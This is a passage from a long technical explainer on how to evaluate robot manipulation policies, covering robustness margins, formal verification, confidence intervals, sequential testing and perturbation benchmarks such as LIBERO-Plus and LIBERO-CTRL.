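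The 2 cm means that every distance in the table could change by any amount less than 2 cm and the run would still pass. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the robustness degree of a signal as how far the signal can change before the verdict on it changes, and notes that the usual score never overstates this. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) distinguishes this from how far a system's parameters can vary while its behaviour stays roughly the same.

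Moving the real vase can change the robot's path in a way that editing the log can't. A camera-guided policy would receive different images and might swing wider or go straight into the vase. A playback policy would repeat its old path, so its clearance is a safety margin, and somebody could push the vase almost 4 cm towards the path before the arm broke the rule. Both policies can produce this log and score 2. Treating a clearance measured in one run as a safety margin assumes that the robot's path wouldn't have changed, which is fair only for machines that don't react to their surroundings.

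Scoring the policy requires more runs. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking requirements that include probabilities, takes many independent traces and calculates the fraction with a positive score, with a confidence interval.

Touch can come closer to a real margin. Before a soft fingertip slides as a whole, the rim of its contact patch starts to slide while the centre still sticks, which roboticists call incipient slip. In the classical model of a round elastic fingertip on a flat surface, the sticking region shrinks as the load approaches the friction limit:

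(radius of sticking region) / (radius of contact patch) = (1 − load/limit)^(1/3)

The ratio is about 0.2 for worn fingertips at 99% of their limit and about 0.8 for fresh rubber at half its limit. A tactile sensor fine enough to resolve the patch could distinguish the two grips in one successful episode, even though their total forces are identical. That measurement gives the margin for weight at that moment, if the model fits the fingertip and the robot wouldn't have changed its squeeze. It doesn't show how often the policy finds such a grip, or whether the cup is about to crack. Measures such as peak pressure and accumulated slip don't predict damage without thresholds for the material, as *HolidayFactory 1.0* notes.

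A recovery is better evidence about a policy than a clean run because it shows how the policy responded to a disturbance. If a walking robot trips over a cable and regains its balance, it can recover from that trip at that point in its stride, at least some of the time. The recovery is also strong evidence that the robot wasn't playing back a fixed sequence of motor commands, since it would probably have fallen if it had been. Inferring that the robot would survive a slightly harder trip requires assuming that similar disturbances have similar outcomes. They often do, but a difference of a few millimetres can determine whether a foot clears the cable.

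Some signs of trouble also appear before a failure. Agia developed monitors that flag inconsistent behaviour or poor progress during a run, without having to be trained on failures. An alarm is a reason to stop the robot, but a run without alarms reveals little more about the success rate than a run without failures does.

### Proofs and other machines

An engineer might also have a mathematical proof about the robot. Suppose a controller shrinks any error by a tenth at each step, and disturbances add at most 0.1 cm per step. If the error is 1 cm or less now, it is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 cm at the next step, and the same holds at every later step. This proof covers infinitely many trajectories without anyone having to record them.

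It is a small example of a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is positive in every unsafe state and that the system can never push from negative to positive. Reachability analysis instead calculates every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. Its Hamilton–Jacobi form assumes that the disturbance is the worst possible at every moment. A proof of either kind can establish a safety margin and a perturbation tolerance, and even a 100% success rate if it covers the whole task and every starting condition. A recording then has a small role, such as confirming that the robot started inside the region the proof covers.

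These methods scale badly. Manganaris and colleagues note that the computation needed for the standard grid-based reachability calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, and the 14 variables of a seven-joint arm need 10²⁸, not counting any variables for a cup. Neural networks can learn approximate certificates for larger systems, but these may be wrong outside the finite set of trajectories used for training. A learned certificate carries no guarantee until somebody verifies it separately, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) also stresses.

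The benchmarks in the verification competition show roughly what the tools attempt. In 2026, the network for the problem of proving a neural controller stable had 275 parameters, and those for checking learned certificates had 1,000 to 4,000. The largest network had 138 million, but it classifies images, and the tools had to check whether small changes to the pixels of a given image could alter its answer. That check covers one decision by the network, whereas a proof about an episode has to follow hundreds of decisions and their effects on the world. An image-based controller for taxiing aircraft had 203,000 parameters, but the tools had to consider only four input numbers, from which a second network generates the camera images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same sizes for all of these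 networks in the 2025 competition.

Large robot policies often have billions of parameters, and Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) consider it infeasible to verify them end to end with current tools. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, they split the policy in two. A large network interprets the images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network, with two layers of 32 units, which also receives safety sensor readings and chooses the action. They verify only the small network, and require it to avoid unsafe actions whatever numbers the large one sends. Where verification fails, a separate program checks the action and replaces it if necessary. The combined system committed no safety violations in three simulated environments. The guarantee is probabilistic. It covers rules such as not driving into obstacles, so a robot could satisfy it and still never reach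 its goal.

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also avoid the largest part of the network, which processes images. They freeze that part and trace a set of possible values through the rest. They then use many sampled rollouts to estimate how far the robot's actions will deviate when the camera moves. Their guarantee holds with a stated probability for camera movements drawn from a stated distribution.

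Every such proof is about a model of the robot and its surroundings, so a proof that assumes a dry counter doesn't apply when the counter is wet. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, warns that formal guarantees hold only when the model and the state estimates accurately represent the task.

A track record from similar machines is less rigorous but much easier to get. Suppose a factory has tested thousands of identical arms running the same policy. It found that 99% of them succeed in 99% of episodes, and that the remaining 1% have an assembly fault and succeed in only 10%. A new arm then shelves one cup. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is faulty drops from 1% to about 0.1%. One success is useful here mostly because the factory's earlier tests had left only one serious possibility to exclude. The inference also assumes that the new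 arm will work in similar conditions. That assumption can easily fail, as it did for the T-shirt-folding policy that failed all eight runs after its laboratory was reorganised. If the assumption holds, the track record can support conclusions about whichever of the three properties the factory tested.

If somebody has a complete recording of one episode, but nothing that connects the conditions in it with conditions that didn't occur, then the policy's success rate could still be almost anything between 0 and 100%, its safety margins could be tiny or enormous, and it could tolerate or fail under almost any disturbance that the episode didn't contain.

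## How much do repeated trials establish?

The obvious remedy is to run the policy again. If the kitchen arm shelves 20 cups in a row, from starting positions that a tester drew at random, we can reasonably rule out a success rate of 10%. A policy that bad would succeed 20 times in a row in only about one in 10²⁰ such tests. A success rate of 85% is harder to rule out, because it would produce 20 straight successes about one time in 26.

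### From a count to an interval

Suppose a tester runs n episodes, draws each initial condition independently from the test distribution, and changes nothing about the policy or the robot in between. Each episode then succeeds with the same probability p, however the others went. Any particular sequence of k successes and n − k failures has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) such sequences, the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. So

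P(k successes) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This binomial formula gives the chance of a count for a known p, but the tester has to estimate p from the count. The usual method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is to discard the values of p that make the observed count too unlikely. For a 95% interval, the tester discards any p that gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. The remaining values form the interval.

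If all n episodes succeed, the lower end of the interval is the value of p at which pⁿ = 0.025:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

After one success in one trial, the 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the policy's success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it runs from 83.2% to 100%.

The "95%" means that if testers applied the method to many policies, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true success rate. Saying that p has a 95% chance of being in one particular interval requires Bayes' rule and a prior belief about p. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) uses this approach, with a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. Under that prior, the lower end of the interval is 15.8% after one success and 83.9% after 20. The choice of method therefore matters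 a lot after one trial and very little after 20.

Most policies fail sometimes, and the intervals are then wide at both ends. These are the intervals when 90% of the trials succeed:

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 20 | 18 | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 50 | 45 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

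The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) approximates the interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, for observed rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. That is 10 percentage points either way for 100 trials, and narrowing it to one point either way takes 10,000.

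### Runs without a failure

People who sell robots would like to report no failures at all. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, which gives

f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. (This is a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% at one end, which is why it uses 0.05 and not 0.025.)

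To support a claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to 473 trials in total. A policy that only just meets the claim usually fails the 299-trial test. If it succeeds in exactly 99% of episodes, it has a 5% chance of completing all 299 without a failure, while a policy that succeeds in 99.9% has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of passing, a manufacturer needs a policy much more reliable than the claim, or a longer test that allows some failures.

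Hundreds of trials can be worth spending on the last percentage point because small differences in success rate matter over repeated use. Suppose a robot arm puts away 100 cups a day. If it succeeds 99% of the time, its chance of a day without a breakage is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it breaks something on most days. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%, and breakages occur on about three days a month. Someone who watched each arm put away only 20 cups would probably see no breakages from either.

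A long run of successes is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it appears. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, then after n straight successes the chance that the next n trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After a robot handles 20 cups without breaking any, the chance that it handles another 20 without breaking any is 21/41, about 51%.

### Comparing two policies

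Researchers usually want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one, and chance now affects both results. Let a and b be the two success rates and m their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with at most a 5% chance of announcing one when the policies are equally good, a tester needs roughly this many trials of each:

n = [1.96·√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84·√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

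The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results scatter by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps are expensive:

| True success rates | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |

Robot researchers rarely run that many. According to Snyder and colleagues, 10 to 60 trials per setting is typical, since a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly. In one of their experiments, a robot arm had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. The policy, called Octo, succeeded in 68 of 100 trials when other objects were on the counter a fifth of the time, and in 59 of 100 when they were there two-fifths of the time. None of the statistical tests they tried could show whether the added clutter lowered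 the success rate. They estimate that showing a difference would take about 500 trials of each setting if the true rates were 59% and 68%. As Snyder and colleagues warn, the inconclusive tests are also not evidence that the two rates are equal.

### Stopping early without cheating

The number of trials in the table depends on a gap that nobody knows in advance, but deciding whether to run more trials after seeing the results makes false alarms more likely with an ordinary statistical test. If a tester runs 20 trials of each policy and continues only if the results are unclear, each look is another opportunity for one policy to appear better by luck. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that a test with a 5% false alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time if it is repeated after each of ten equal batches.

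A sequential test allows for the repeated looks. One by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, is simple enough to do by hand. It works like a bet on the new policy:

1. The tester starts with a stake of 1.
2. Before each pair of trials, the tester chooses a number ξ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results. It determines how much of the stake to risk.
3. Both policies attempt the task, and the tester scores each attempt from 0 to 1.
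4. The tester multiplies the stake by 1 + ξ(new score − old score).
5. If the stake reaches 20, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. Otherwise the test continues until the trials run out.

With ξ = 0.5, a test might begin like this:

| Pair | New policy | Old policy | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | failure | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | success | success | 1 | 1.50 |
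| 3 | success | failure | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | failure | success | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | success | failure | 1.5 | 1.69 |

Eight straight wins for the new policy would raise the stake from 1 to 25.6 and end the test. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the tester's game is fair or losing. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% even if the tester checks the stake after every pair. For any other rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

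The team's 2025 method, STEP, handles only successes and failures but uses more of the permitted risk. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and a program works out beforehand which scores justify stopping after each one. The program divides the 5% risk evenly, so a maximum of 50 trials allows 0.1 percentage points for each. For each trial, it picks as many stopping scores as it can while keeping the chance that two equally good policies would reach them within the allowed risk.

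Snyder and colleagues tried STEP on two versions of a towel-folding policy, one of which had trained for longer. The versions succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and STEP could have identified the better one after 19. In another comparison, a policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80% of trials with a familiar towel and mug and in 28% with unfamiliar ones, and eight trials of each were enough to detect the difference. A sequential test saves the most trials when the gap is large, but the tester still needs hundreds of trials to establish a small one.

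### Scoring partial success

A tester can also learn more from each trial by scoring partial progress. Suppose that in one pair of trials on a six-step task, the new policy completes five steps and the old one completes two. Both fail, so a success-or-failure score leaves the stake unchanged and the tester learns nothing. A graded score gives 5/6 and 2/6, and with ξ = 0.5, the stake grows by a quarter.

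In their 2026 paper, Snyder and colleagues measured the savings on results that the Toyota team had already collected for ten long tasks, five in simulation and five on real robots. They calculated when each test would have stopped, and counted the full number of trials if it never reached a decision. The totals cover both policies:

| | Planned trials | Success or failure (STEP) | Graded scores |
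|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Fifty trials of each policy weren't enough to find a difference in success rate at cutting an apple, but 29 were enough to find one in graded scores. The comparison was inconclusive with either kind of score for two other tasks, including installing a bicycle rotor.

These savings come partly from answering an easier question. A graded test compares average progress, and the policy that makes more progress isn't always the one that finishes more often. Suppose one policy always completes the first five of six steps but never the last, while another finishes 70% of the time and otherwise freezes at the start. The first averages 0.83 and the second 0.70, so a graded test would eventually rank the policy that never finishes higher. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 simulated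 tasks, shows a similar mismatch between simple and complex tasks. The best policy tested completed 29.7% of the simple tasks and 13.5% of the complex ones, but its average graded score was higher on the complex tasks (0.44 against 0.39).

Graded scores help a researcher improve a policy, but a buyer who needs a robot to put cups on a shelf should ask for the success rate, even though measuring it takes more trials.

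### Running the trials fairly

These calculations assume that the policies faced comparable conditions. In the T-shirt experiment, the team gave both policies the same five starts because an unlucky choice of starts could have reversed the ranking. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence about which policy is better, because B's whole lead comes from two extra successes in the ten runs from difficult starts. Two policies that both succeed 40% of the time from such starts would differ by at least two successes in about half of all experiments of that size.

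Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a protocol to keep such comparisons fair. Before any trials, the person who designed the behaviour writes down exactly what counts as success, and somebody else judges the runs, which tends to expose vague wording. For each trial, the evaluator puts the objects in the same places, using marks on the table or a photograph laid over the live camera image. The policies take turns within one session, so that a change in the light affects them all, and the evaluator doesn't know which one is running. The same people should evaluate every policy, and they shouldn't have recorded the demonstrations, because anyone who did knows how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

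The evaluator also answers yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the arm hit anything or picked up the spatula. For the policy that flipped every pancake but rarely served one, the answers showed that the problem began with picking the pancake up, which the robot did in only 5 of 23 runs.

### What researchers do in practice

Published results often omit the information needed to calculate an interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found a trial count in only 70, though it may have missed some. Almost all the papers define success, but no two define it the same way. For grasping, one requires the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation.

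The Toyota study, one of the most careful so far, tested whether a policy trained first on hundreds of tasks and then on one outperforms a specialist trained only on that one. It included 1,800 real trials, run blind and in random order, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation there were 200 for each combination and over 47,000 in total. The tasks were made hard enough to target success rates around 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart.

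Even so, many of the individual comparisons were inconclusive. On 16 simulated tasks that were part of the broad training, under ordinary conditions, the broadly trained policy was clearly better on three, clearly worse on one, and not clearly different on the other 12. This is roughly what the formula predicts. For success rates near 50%, 200 trials of each policy reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more, and 50 trials only gaps of about 28 or more. The broadly trained policy did perform better when the team pooled the tasks. In Epoch AI's summary that this policy matched or outperformed specialists on nearly all tasks, "matched" often means that the trials didn't show a clear difference.

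The trials also revealed behaviour that a video of a success would not have shown. On a task of turning a cup upside down, one policy succeeded in 33.5% of 200 simulated runs. In 89 of those runs, the robot never moved from its starting position. On another task, turning a mug the right way up, success rates were higher on the real robot than in simulation. People decided when to end the real trials, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the Toyota team applied the simulator's time limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level.

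*RoboLab* shows that general-purpose policies still often fail at tasks they haven't practised. Yang and colleagues tested five policies trained only on real robot data, and the best completed 28.0% of its runs and the second best 15.5%. Simulation makes such large tests practical, but the results are for simulated robots.

Companies report much higher figures for narrower jobs. According to Epoch AI's 2026 review, which collects many of these figures, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. If those napkins count as independent trials, the 95% interval is about 98.6% to 99.8%, which is good evidence about that one task. Physical Intelligence reports 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. For some products, there is no count of trials. Epoch AI infers that certain underwater vehicles are well above 99% reliable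 because several organisations have used them for years. That is a reasonable guess, but customers may also tolerate failures when the alternative is to send a diver.

### When trials are not independent

The binomial formula gives the wrong answer if the trials share a cause of success or failure. Suppose a tester arranges ten scenes and runs the policy ten times in each. If one scene has a glare that blinds the camera, all ten runs there may fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if runs in the same scene are no more alike than runs in different scenes, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m runs in each scene, n trials are worth about as much as

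n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ = 0.5, the tester's 100 trials are worth about 18, and the margin of error is about 23 percentage points instead of 10.

The T-shirt results suggest that ρ can be at least that large. If policy A's true success rate is 100% from three starts and 30% from the other two, ρ is about 0.58, and its 25 runs give as much information as seven or eight independent ones. This smaller number applies if the five starts are meant to represent all the ways a shirt might lie on a table. For a claim about those five starts alone, repeated runs are a good design, and the interval is narrower than the binomial one.

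Hardware also changes during a test as motors warm up, fingertips wear and cameras slip. If the policies take turns, these changes affect them about equally and the comparison is still fair, but neither success rate describes how the robot will perform next month. A few repeat trials can at least detect a change. If policy A still had its earlier success rate of 65%, the chance of its eight straight failures after the laboratory's reorganisation would be about 1 in 4,400.

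Retries can make a success rate look better than it is. A policy that succeeds in 60% of attempts would succeed within three attempts 93.6% of the time if the attempts were independent. Attempts often aren't independent because, as *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out, a robot that simply tries again tends to repeat its mistake. A failed attempt may also break the object, such as a cup, and make a retry impossible. Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence's bedroom-tidying robot often doesn't succeed on its first try, so its success rate depends on how many tries the tester allows. Evaluators can also inflate the success rate without noticing if they restart a run that began badly and don't count it.

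The 299 successes came from one version of the policy, and an updated version may fail where that one succeeded. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, therefore expect engineers to validate new network weights before release. In principle, the count restarts from zero after each update unless the engineer has reason to think the change couldn't have made anything worse.

Even before release, choosing the version with the best test results tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose a team saves 20 versions during training, all with a true success rate of 60%, and tests each one 20 times. The best result will typically be around 80%, purely by luck. If the team publishes that figure, other people who run the policy will probably see a lower success rate. To get an unbiased figure, the team needs to test the chosen version again and count only the new trials. The Toyota team's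 intervals are also limited because they apply to particular trained networks and don't show how much the results would vary if somebody repeated the training.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so serious that even one in a million episodes is too many. To show that the kitchen arm crushes somebody's fingers less often than that, the rule of three requires three million episodes without an injury. At a minute each, that would take one arm almost six years of continuous work, or 100 arms about three weeks. People would also have to keep putting their hands near the robot during the trials.

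Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe, a fleet would have to cover

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Pinning down the car's actual fatality rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers and regulators would need other methods as well.

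Driving data since then fit the argument fairly well. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected of human drivers on comparable roads. Such injuries are common enough for that distance to reveal a large difference, but deaths are too rare. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without one. Waymo could collect so many miles because it was already carrying passengers. It updated its software along the way, so the total describes a series of versions.

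*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing aircraft software long enough to show it is sufficiently reliable is impractical. Suppose a flight-control system must fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

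Combining less reliable parts doesn't avoid this problem, because the calculated reliability depends on the parts failing independently. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers can confirm independence only by observing how often the programs fail together, and such failures are too rare to observe. If the programs share a flaw that shows up once in a million hours, the system fails about 1,000 times as often as calculated. The same worry applies to a robot with two neural networks that check each other, especially if both learned from the same demonstrations.

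A tester can count something more frequent than injuries, such as near misses. An event 100 times as common needs only a hundredth of the trials. But the result supports a conclusion about injuries only if near misses and injuries rise and fall together, and a change to the policy could reduce one without reducing the other.

### What the trials were drawn from

A success rate is specific to a test distribution, and more trials only measure it more precisely for that distribution. Suppose the arm always fails on a wet counter, and the counter is wet in 1 in 1,000 test episodes. There is a 74% chance that 299 trials will include no wet counter, in which case the arm could easily pass its test, but it will fail constantly for a customer who wipes the counter before every meal.

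If the tester sampled a condition and recorded it, the customer can recalculate the success rate with different weights. For somebody whose shirts always land in one of the two difficult positions, policy A's estimated success rate drops from 72% to 30%, though the lower figure is rough because it rests on only ten runs. Recalculation is impossible for conditions that never came up, so no number of napkin-folding runs would show whether DYNA's robot can fold a fitted sheet.

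Repeated trials under ordinary conditions reveal least about safety margins, since a grip that slips at 310 grams could still succeed a million times with ordinary cups. They also reveal little about how well the arm tolerates disturbances, because in most episodes nobody disturbs it. Finding out whether the arm can cope with a wet counter, a heavier mug or a shove requires trials that include those conditions.

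## What is learned by changing the conditions on purpose?

In a controlled perturbation test, the tester changes one factor by measured amounts and keeps the task and everything else the same. The tester runs several episodes at each amount and plots the success rate against the severity of the change. For example, a tester can give the kitchen arm heavier and heavier cups to find the weight at which it starts dropping them.

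### From a curve to a margin

Suppose the heaviest cup in the kitchen weighs 300 grams, and the arm makes 20 attempts at each of five weights:

| Cup weight (grams) | Successes in 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 350 | 19 | 75% to 100% |
| 400 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 450 | 7 | 15% to 59% |
| 500 | 1 | 0% to 25% |

If failure means that the success rate drops to half its usual level, the tester needs the weight at which the curve crosses 50%. A straight line between the results for 400 and 450 grams crosses it at

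400 + 50 × (80 − 50)/(80 − 35) ≈ 433 grams

so the safety margin is about 133 grams. The intervals are wide, but they put the crossing somewhere between 400 and 500 grams, provided that heavier cups are never easier. A hundred attempts with 300-gram cups could not have located it.

Each curve covers one kind of change, so to map the arm's perturbation tolerance, the tester needs a curve for every kind of disturbance that matters and then has to consider combinations. With six kinds of change at five severities each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to combine all six. Testing each combination 20 times would take 312,500 episodes. Testers therefore mostly change one thing at a time and hope that the results are informative about the combinations.

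### Six policies and six kinds of change

Most large tests of this kind run in simulation, and many use LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Several succeed in more than 95% of ordinary LIBERO episodes.

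*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) introduced LIBERO-CTRL to test whether a policy's tolerance of single changes predicts its tolerance of several at once. It tested six policies under six kinds of change: a moved camera, different lighting, a different starting pose for the gripper, noisy or blurred images, errors in how the arm carries out commands, and a reworded instruction.

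To set the severity, they gave each measurable parameter its own unit, σ. A change of Δp in a parameter then counts as u = Δp/σ, and the severity of a change that involves several parameters is

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The three levels are r = 2, 4 and 8. At r = 8, a change confined to one parameter could move the camera 27.9° around the scene or make the light four times as bright. Rewordings have no physical unit, so their three levels range from replacing words to rebuilding sentences.

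For each of the 40 tasks, Sawada and Kasahara picked ten starting arrangements at random, for 400 configurations in total. They assigned the changes before running any policy. Each policy then attempted every configuration seven times per severity, once under each of the six changes alone and once under all six together, with each change applied by exactly the same amount. This gave 8,400 episodes per policy, plus 2,000 without any change.

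The policy UniVLA succeeded in 93.9% of the unchanged episodes, 88.8% of those with the strongest lighting changes, and 3.8% of those with the strongest camera changes. Another policy, PredVLA, performed fairly well under several of the physical changes, but its performance collapsed when the instruction was reworded.

### Why single changes don't predict combinations

Suppose a moved camera and a dim lamp, tested separately, each reduce a policy's success rate to 75%. If both cause failures in the same quarter of configurations, the policy passes both tests in the other 75%. If they cause failures in different quarters, it passes both in only 50%. The two success rates are the same in either case, so a tester needs to know which configurations failed to tell the cases apart.

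Even that doesn't determine what happens when both changes occur together. Sawada and Kasahara define two kinds of surprise:

- An emergent failure is a configuration in which the policy succeeds under every change alone but fails under all of them together.
- A compensated success is a configuration in which the policy fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all of them together.

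If R_e and R_c are the shares of configurations with each kind of surprise, then

(success rate under all changes together) − (share that succeeded under every change alone) = R_c − R_e

Emergent failures and compensated successes can therefore cancel out. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 54 of the 400 configurations were emergent failures (13.50%) and 55 were compensated successes (13.75%). The outcome changed in 109 configurations (27.25%), but the net difference was only one configuration (0.25 percentage points). A tester who compared only the totals would have thought combining the changes made no difference.

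A compensated success can happen when two errors cancel. For example, a moved camera might make the arm reach a centimetre too far to the left while a motor fault pulls it a centimetre to the right. Sawada and Kasahara did not identify the causes in their tests.

Chance can also produce such surprises in a policy that draws its actions at random. Suppose a policy has an independent 95% chance of success under each single change, and a 73.5% chance under all six together. It would succeed under all six single changes in 0.95⁶ ≈ 73.5% of configurations, so the net difference would be zero, but about 39% of outcomes would still change by luck. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the test for the three policies that act partly at random, and neither R_e nor R_c moved by more than 2.75 points. This doesn't rule out luck, which would also produce repeatable rates. OpenVLA-OFT isn't one of those three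 policies, so its 109 changed outcomes are better evidence of a real effect of the combination.

In other cases, the unexpected results were mostly failures. A policy called VLA-JEPA failed in 52 of the 400 configurations when all six changes occurred together at the mildest severity. Three-quarters of those failures (39) were emergent, meaning that testing the changes separately would not have revealed them.

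Testing a policy on each change separately doesn't show how well it tolerates them together. An engineer who expects a dim kitchen and a badly mounted camera should test the arm with both at once. LIBERO-CTRL always combines all six changes, so its results can't show which two or three of them caused a particular failure.

### How large the drops are

An earlier benchmark shows how common such weaknesses were in 2025. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the models:

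| | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Background | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 25.3 | 26.8 |

UniVLA's weakness to camera changes appears in both benchmarks, although the two teams chose and scaled the changes differently.

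Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two conditions changed at once. If the two changes act independently, the success rate under both should be the product of the two separate rates divided by the rate with no change. For the camera and the starting pose, that is 0.597 × 0.372/0.971, or about 23%. The policy consistently did worse than this rule predicts across the pairs they tested.

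A small drop in success isn't always a sign of robustness, because the policy may be ignoring the input that was changed. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope well with reworded instructions, but it did so largely by ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to go for the original object.

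They found a similar explanation for why some models tolerate changes in lighting. When they blacked out the main camera but left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. The wrist camera is close to the object, so changes in the room's lighting affect its images less. Models without a wrist camera did much worse when the lighting changed. An engineer who knows this can predict that dirt on the wrist camera might matter a great deal, which the lighting curve alone would not suggest.

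*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes most scores above 90% on the original tasks to rote memorisation. Its standard tests change the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), each reported figure comes from 200 episodes, 20 for each of ten tasks. That is enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a difference of a few percentage points.

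The drops have become smaller since then. In 2025, the best overall score on LIBERO-Plus for a model without special training was 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a newer policy that scores 98.2% under the original conditions, so that policy still fails about one perturbed episode in eight. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for another policy, which scores 96.75% under the original conditions.

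### Changes in the middle of an episode

In these tests, the change is made before the episode starts. But in a kitchen, somebody may move the cup while the arm is reaching for it. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated eight such events, including a moved target, a shifted camera and a new obstacle. They ran 8,000 pairs of episodes for each of 14 policies. Both episodes in a pair have the same start and the same actions until the gripper nears the object, when the event occurs in only one of them.

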